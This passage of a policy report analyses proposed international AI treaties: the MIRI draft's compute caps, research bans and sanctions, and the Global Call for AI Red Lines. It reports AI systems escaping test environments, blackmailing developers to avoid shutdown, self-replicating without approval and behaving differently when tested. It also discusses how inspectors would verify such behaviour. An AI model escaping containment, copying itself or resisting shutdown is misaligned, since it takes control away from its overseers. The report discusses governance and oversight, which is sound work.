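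That model might still be harmless, since Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level they expect to be dangerous. Suppose danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. If the compute needed kept falling by a factor of 3 each year, 10²² FLOP would be enough after about ten and a half years, roughly half of the 20 years ControlAI wants its ban to last. To make the cap last the full 20 years, governments would have to slow the yearly improvement to a factor of about 1.8. A research ban could therefore help even if quite a lot of research continued. A sudden breakthrough is harder to guard against. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of seven.

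Members would therefore ban or monitor research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned work. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

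Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. They estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But many more people could work on banned ideas, since about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences and millions have basic training. The closest precedent is the American law that makes some nuclear weapons information secret as soon as anyone thinks of it, and its constitutionality remains unsettled. The precedent is also imperfect because a nuclear physicist needs uranium to do much harm, while Scher and colleagues concede that a few AI researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

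They also respond to fears of authoritarian abuse by arguing that a race to superintelligence could put far more power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This is a reason to prefer the treaty to an uncontrolled race, but it does not protect a researcher whose government uses the interviews to find dissidents. To guard against that abuse, the draft relies mostly on narrow powers and limits on what inspectors may share.

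The draft restricts training much more than the use of finished models, an approach that may already be out of date. It was chosen because the models available in August 2025 didn't seem able to speed up work on superintelligence very much. Scher and colleagues warn that stronger models would require more invasive controls on use. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. A treaty that only froze AI at its present level would now leave much more capable systems running than it would have in August 2025.

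### Sanctions and the risk of war

Article XII allows members to take "Protective Actions" against anyone building superintelligence or about to, including countries outside the treaty. They would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or there was no time, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and members would have to explain it publicly and promise to stop once the threat was over. They couldn't use it to annex territory or overthrow a government, and they would agree not to retaliate against a justified attack.

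Under the draft treaty, any member could act on "credible evidence" without the Council's approval. The Council would review the attack, but it couldn't find against the United States or China without that country's agreement. A country outside the treaty wouldn't have consented to being attacked. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies to an armed attack, and a training run isn't an armed attack even if it turns out to be more dangerous than one.

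Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force this way, and that a clear threat makes violations less likely. They point to the Stuxnet computer virus, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and to the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The same threat against Russia or China could start a nuclear war, and both governments know that Washington would hesitate. Intelligence can also be wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. A state could find a data center much more easily than it could prove from outside what the computers were running.

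A ban might still need the possibility of force, since sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The draft's provision for force would probably work against a small country or a company, but be least reliable against the states most able to build superintelligence.

### Starting and ending the ban

Scher and colleagues outline a gradual route to the full treaty. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential information about data centres and warn each other of large training runs. After testing verification methods together, they would adopt binding limits. This resembles the history of nuclear arms control, but Scher and colleagues say that every year of delay makes verification harder. The earlier MIRI draft advises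 against starting with smaller steps, because the situation may not get much clearer before it is too late.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty as a milder alternative. Developers could exceed a compute threshold if their models, security and management passed audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if auditors found unacceptable risks.

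The MIRI draft has no end date. Its commentary suggests lifting the ban once alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a record of success over several years and experts agree that its methods work. It also suggests requiring protection against misuse and a carefully monitored global project to develop AI. These conditions are sensible, but the treaty's articles make none of them binding. Since the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

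Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, which the treaty forbids. Researchers might therefore be unable to show that their methods work without first training the models they need permission to build. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but an exception large enough to show whether the methods work could create the danger the ban is supposed to prevent. *A Narrow Path* faces much the same problem in Phase 2.

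A country can leave the treaty after a year's notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment. Other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Strict exit terms are hard to avoid in a treaty like this, though they'd give a major power a strong reason not to join.

### China and the incentive to defect

ControlAI's plan depends on national regulators independent enough to resist politicians and companies. China has no such regulators. In 2020 its securities regulator halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulation. Local officials can also undermine national rules. During China's campaign against air pollution, some provinces under-reported emissions to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A city that depended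 on a large AI company might similarly under-report the company's compute use.

This is a serious flaw in Phase 0, but a treaty can work without independent regulators if outsiders can check the results. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese agencies that answer to the Communist Party. The MIRI draft would put American inspectors in Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors in American ones, so neither country would need to trust the other's regulators very much.

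Inspections don't help if a government openly decides to leave a treaty. Miotti's argument assumes that the West and its allies control the chip supply, but China is building its own, and a country that can make enough advanced chips has much less to fear from export controls. The United States is in a similar position because of its influence over the existing supply chain. It has also left arms treaties it no longer wanted, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

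The draft includes measures meant to slow defection. The Council could limit annual chip production, and members could sell one another chip-making machines only with American and Chinese approval. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures: kill switches that let the United States and China disable each other's chips, hardware that needs regular permission from several countries, or data centres in third countries. They leave these out of the treaty text to keep it minimal.

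Even without them, China might object to the ban on research into better chips, which would freeze its industry behind Taiwan's. The United States would give up its lead in AI, while China would give up its best chance to stop depending on foreign chipmakers. Beijing might accept that if it feared superintelligence enough. Otherwise it would have good reason to delay signing until its own factories had caught up.

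## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and how governments have responded

A red line is a specific AI use or behaviour that is never allowed. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree on a short list of red lines and let other AI development continue, which is a much smaller request than a worldwide monopoly or a ban on superintelligence.

Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its organisers were CeSIA, The Future Society (a nonprofit that advises governments on AI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine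 former heads of state or ministers. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations.

Some signatories work at the leading laboratories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign at the launch, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that joined the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, signed as an organisation. It had no safety framework in December 2025, so signing evidently requires very little of a company.

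The signatories want an international agreement on red lines to be operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They don't specify the lines. The organisers offer examples but endorse none, because they think scientists and diplomats should define the lines together. Leaving the lines open probably helped attract a wide range of supporters, including both PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Marcus explains in *AI red lines* that he signed despite doubts about the word "soon" and a different view of what current models are doing. But without specified lines, governments can also welcome the general idea without giving anything up, and it's hard to say which agreement would satisfy the campaign.

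### Uses and behaviours

Some red lines would restrict how people and governments use AI, regardless of what the systems are capable of. Two of the campaign's examples are bans on letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons and on using AI for mass surveillance.

Other red lines would restrict how AI systems behave, making developers responsible for compliance. The campaign's examples include bans on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and on systems that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

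Governments could address the same harm with a rule about how people use AI or a rule about how AI behaves. Supporters of the campaign use impersonation as an example in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. A fraudster who made a model imitate someone's voice would break a rule about use. A rule about behaviour would instead require the developer to build a model that never claims to be human, even when a user orders it to. The rule about behaviour is far more demanding, since a single successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) could put the developer in breach.

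The examples also differ in when they would apply. The one on weapons of mass destruction forbids only deploying a system that helps to make them, while the one on self-replication forbids even developing a system that can replicate itself. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). A ban on deployment alone could miss an accident like this because it happened during a test.

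### How the campaign would enforce them

The campaign wants any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. National regulators would license advanced systems, order safety audits and punish companies. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would write standard audits and check systems from any country. The campaign's outline includes no penalty for a government that protects its own companies. Trager and colleagues, by contrast, would restrict trade with such a country, and the MIRI draft would ultimately allow force.

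The organisers propose starting from the danger thresholds that companies wrote under the Seoul commitments. Governments would make these consistent, strengthen them, and put them into national regulation and public procurement. This would save time, and companies would find it hard to dismiss rules they had first drafted themselves. But several companies have since weakened their promises to pause, so diplomats who start later may have a weaker text to work from.

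### Self-replication as a treaty clause

The campaign's supporters think autonomous self-replication is easier to define than a vaguer behaviour such as "power-seeking", because copying is an identifiable action. An illustrative clause might be:

> Each party shall stop developers in its territory from training, keeping or releasing any AI system that can copy itself to a computer outside the developer's control and run there, unless a responsible person has approved that copy.

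A ban on AI systems copying themselves needs to define "copy itself". It should allow cloud software to start extra copies of a chatbot when more people use it, which happens routinely, but prohibit a model from stealing its own weights and renting a server with stolen money. A harder case is when a user asks an AI agent to install a freely available model on a rented server, and it happens to be the same model the agent runs on. If the user's request counts as approval, anyone can approve a dangerous copy, but if it doesn't, a fairly ordinary job violates the treaty. The supporters suggest agreeing on the clear cases first, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

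The word "can" is more troublesome. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so copying one takes little more than a few standard commands. A strict ban on models that can copy themselves would therefore outlaw most open-weight models that are good at using a computer. Banning only unapproved copying would allow these models, but inspectors would then have to predict what a model will do, which is harder than testing what it can do.

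To test for unapproved copying, inspectors could put the model in a sealed network with its own weights, ordinary tools and a task that an extra copy would help with. A working copy on another machine would show a breach. To test whether the model can copy itself, they would tell it to do so.

Inspectors need to see a model copy itself only once to prove a breach, but trials without any copying are much weaker evidence of compliance. If a model copies itself with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no copies in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 30,000 trials with no copies, inspectors could therefore be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that performed a million similar tasks a day could still break the rule about 100 times a day. Conditions are also harder outside the trials, since attackers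 search for the rare prompts that work and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

The campaign's supporters concede that developers of today's language models "probably" can't prove that their systems will respect a red line. They would still require proof in advance, as regulators do for nuclear plants, and send developers who couldn't supply it "back to the drawing board". Like Miotti's licensing tier, this requirement could come close to a moratorium, which makes the campaign's claim that red lines would allow innovation to continue less reassuring to companies. A looser standard would let development continue but provide much less of the certainty the campaign promises.

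A national AI safety institute could test a model before the company used it internally and again before release, and the international body could repeat a sample of the tests. Testing only after release would be too late, because nobody can recall weights that are already public. A digital fingerprint of the weights would show whether the company had released the same model that the institute tested. If the model failed, the government would order the developer to stop using it and isolate the weights, and other members would bar the model from their markets.

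The clause would still be narrow. An OpenAI model reached another company's systems in July, but it wouldn't have broken this rule unless it also copied itself there. Governments would need a separate red line against escaping a test environment.

### The campaign's own milestones

The signatories want a working agreement by the end of 2026, but under the organisers' suggested timetable, governments would only have started treaty negotiations by then. States would endorse some initial red lines at the Delhi AI summit in February 2026. In July, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva would produce a document defining clear and verifiable red lines. By December, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them.

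The organisers held a workshop in Delhi, but their account of the campaign's progress mentions no endorsement of red lines by the governments there. The Geneva dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July, days after a new UN scientific panel of 40 experts published its first report, according to UN News (2026). The panel warned of catastrophic harm from AI acting alone or from people misusing it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The organisers had hoped the panel would produce a more specific brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. In late September, they were still urging governments to open negotiations.

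The organisers held six workshops in five countries, and the same areas of concern came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. They think this may show convergence on what is unacceptable. It's a useful start, but definitions are much harder to agree on than topics, and people who accept an invitation to a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them.

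### The UN General Assembly and after

The closest thing to the ministerial statement the campaign wanted came on 21 September 2026. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president published, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission agreed that AI must stay under human control. They called on companies to adopt mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. More leaders signed within days. The statement does not call for negotiations to create the institution, and it contains no red lines or deadline. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were absent, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

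Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had been more direct two weeks earlier. He told the Human Rights Council that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". He called for red lines and independent verification, and wanted both AI companies' home governments and the countries in the companies' supply chains to take part, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). Türk can't compel any of these countries to act, but including those in the supply chain makes sense because they have some power over companies based elsewhere.

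On 24 September, two of the campaign's organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, joined AI Safety Connect in proposing a specific red line. *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build or improve their successors with little human direction, until it can be done safely. Governments would turn the companies' own thresholds into a common one that independent experts verify. An authority with enforcement powers would also oversee models that companies use only internally. The demand is much clearer than the original call, but the limit would be as hard to define as ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs.

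Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should "explore all options, including the idea of" a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. The headline of Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) makes this sound firmer than it was. At the Asia Society, Balakrishnan posed the idea as a question and opposed halting AI development, according to Prokerala's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). A framework convention is a treaty in which states first agree on principles and institutions, then negotiate detailed limits in later protocols. It would bind the countries that ratified it, though perhaps to very little at first.

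UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the same meeting to call for a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. In late November, he urged nations to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). That deadline would fall almost a year after the Global Call's. Someone else will have to press for it, because Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026).

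UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced another plan on 30 November, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the talks would at least involve the right governments. But G20 declarations have no legal force, and the group works by consensus.

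The United States is the main obstacle to stronger international rules on AI. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (Bloomberg, 2026). US opposition has been consistent. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, a senior adviser, had rejected global governance of AI in very similar terms a year earlier.

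The US government may be more open to a deal with China alone. The two governments agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails at their 2026 summit. But the nuclear agreement is a political statement with no inspections, and the two governments have so far only discussed guardrails.

### What exists in early December 2026

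With less than four weeks until the deadline, governments haven't reached an international agreement on red lines for advanced AI or opened negotiations on one. None of the autumn's statements and proposals is legally binding. The General Assembly could still pass a resolution before 31 December, but it would only be a recommendation.

Some narrower rules are binding. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI within the EU, such as social scoring. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds countries that have ratified it once it takes effect for them. It requires them to consider whether some uses of AI need a ban, but it doesn't ban any, and it doesn't cover national defence. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance,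 though several of them run large surveillance systems.

These rules mainly concern how people use AI. Safety advocates worry most about behaviour such as self-replication and recursive self-improvement, and an international limit on either is still only a proposal.

### Vague lines and slow treaties

Some of the campaign's examples would be almost impossible to apply as they stand. One would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Under this rule, a legal model could become illegal simply because software companies had become slower at issuing fixes. The campaign can fairly answer that these are examples and that diplomats would draft the real text. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out technical details in long annexes, but these list substances that a laboratory can identify, and no AI test is as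 dependable.

Autonomous weapons are a discouraging example of how long drafting could take. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for these weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. At the rate of progress assumed in the MIRI draft, the compute needed for a given AI ability would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million in 13 years.

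Treaties can move faster when reluctant countries can't block them. In 1996 the same UN forum, which works by consensus, failed to ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 of them signed the Mine Ban Treaty 14 months later. A coalition could probably write an AI treaty as quickly, but it is unclear whether the treaty would matter without the countries that build the most powerful models.

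### What the older treaties show

The campaign cites several older agreements to show that rivals can cooperate against a common danger. Two of them, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, came into force during the Cold War. But the biological convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme after joining. This history supports the campaign's call for verification more than its optimism about cooperation.

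The Chemical Weapons Convention created an inspection body, which has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. This is probably the campaign's best precedent for verification, but it covers only what states declared, and Syria used chemical weapons after it joined. Inspectors can also confirm that a shell has been destroyed more easily than they could confirm that a model has been deleted, because a copy of its weights fits on a few hard drives.

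Human cloning is a poor precedent for a binding agreement. In the early 2000s, most governments wanted to ban cloning babies but disagreed over whether to ban cloning embryos for research. The treaty effort failed, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34. AI negotiators could make the same mistake if they delayed a widely supported limit, such as one on self-replication, until everyone agreed about surveillance or autonomous weapons.

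The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is more encouraging. It restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and eventually every UN member joined. Governments could put similar pressure on countries outside an AI agreement because the AI supply chain is also concentrated. But the United States pushed for the ozone agreement, and chemical companies could sell substitutes. No obvious substitute would satisfy a government determined to have the best frontier model.

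The campaign uses the Mine Ban Treaty to show that smaller powers can act without the largest militaries. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty still did a lot of good because each member that destroyed its mines made its own land and its neighbours safer. But if the danger from advanced AI comes from a few laboratories in the United States and China, a promise by Norway or Kenya not to build a self-replicating model removes very little of it.

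The mine treaty also weakened in 2025, when Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced their withdrawal because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Finland's president then helped lead the 2026 statement on controlling AI. A country could well leave an AI treaty for the same reason if it thought a rival outside it was gaining a military advantage.

Smaller powers can restrict access to their markets, a tool that the mine treaty lacked. After the leaders' statement, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, urged every country to exclude AI companies that fail basic safety requirements (*Statement*, 2026). American companies want customers in Germany, Canada and Australia, so a coalition that included those countries could demand independent tests even if the United States refused to join. This would work fairly well for products on sale. It would do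 much less about recursive self-improvement, because a company could sell a compliant model abroad while using a more dangerous one in its own laboratory, where the coalition would have no inspectors.
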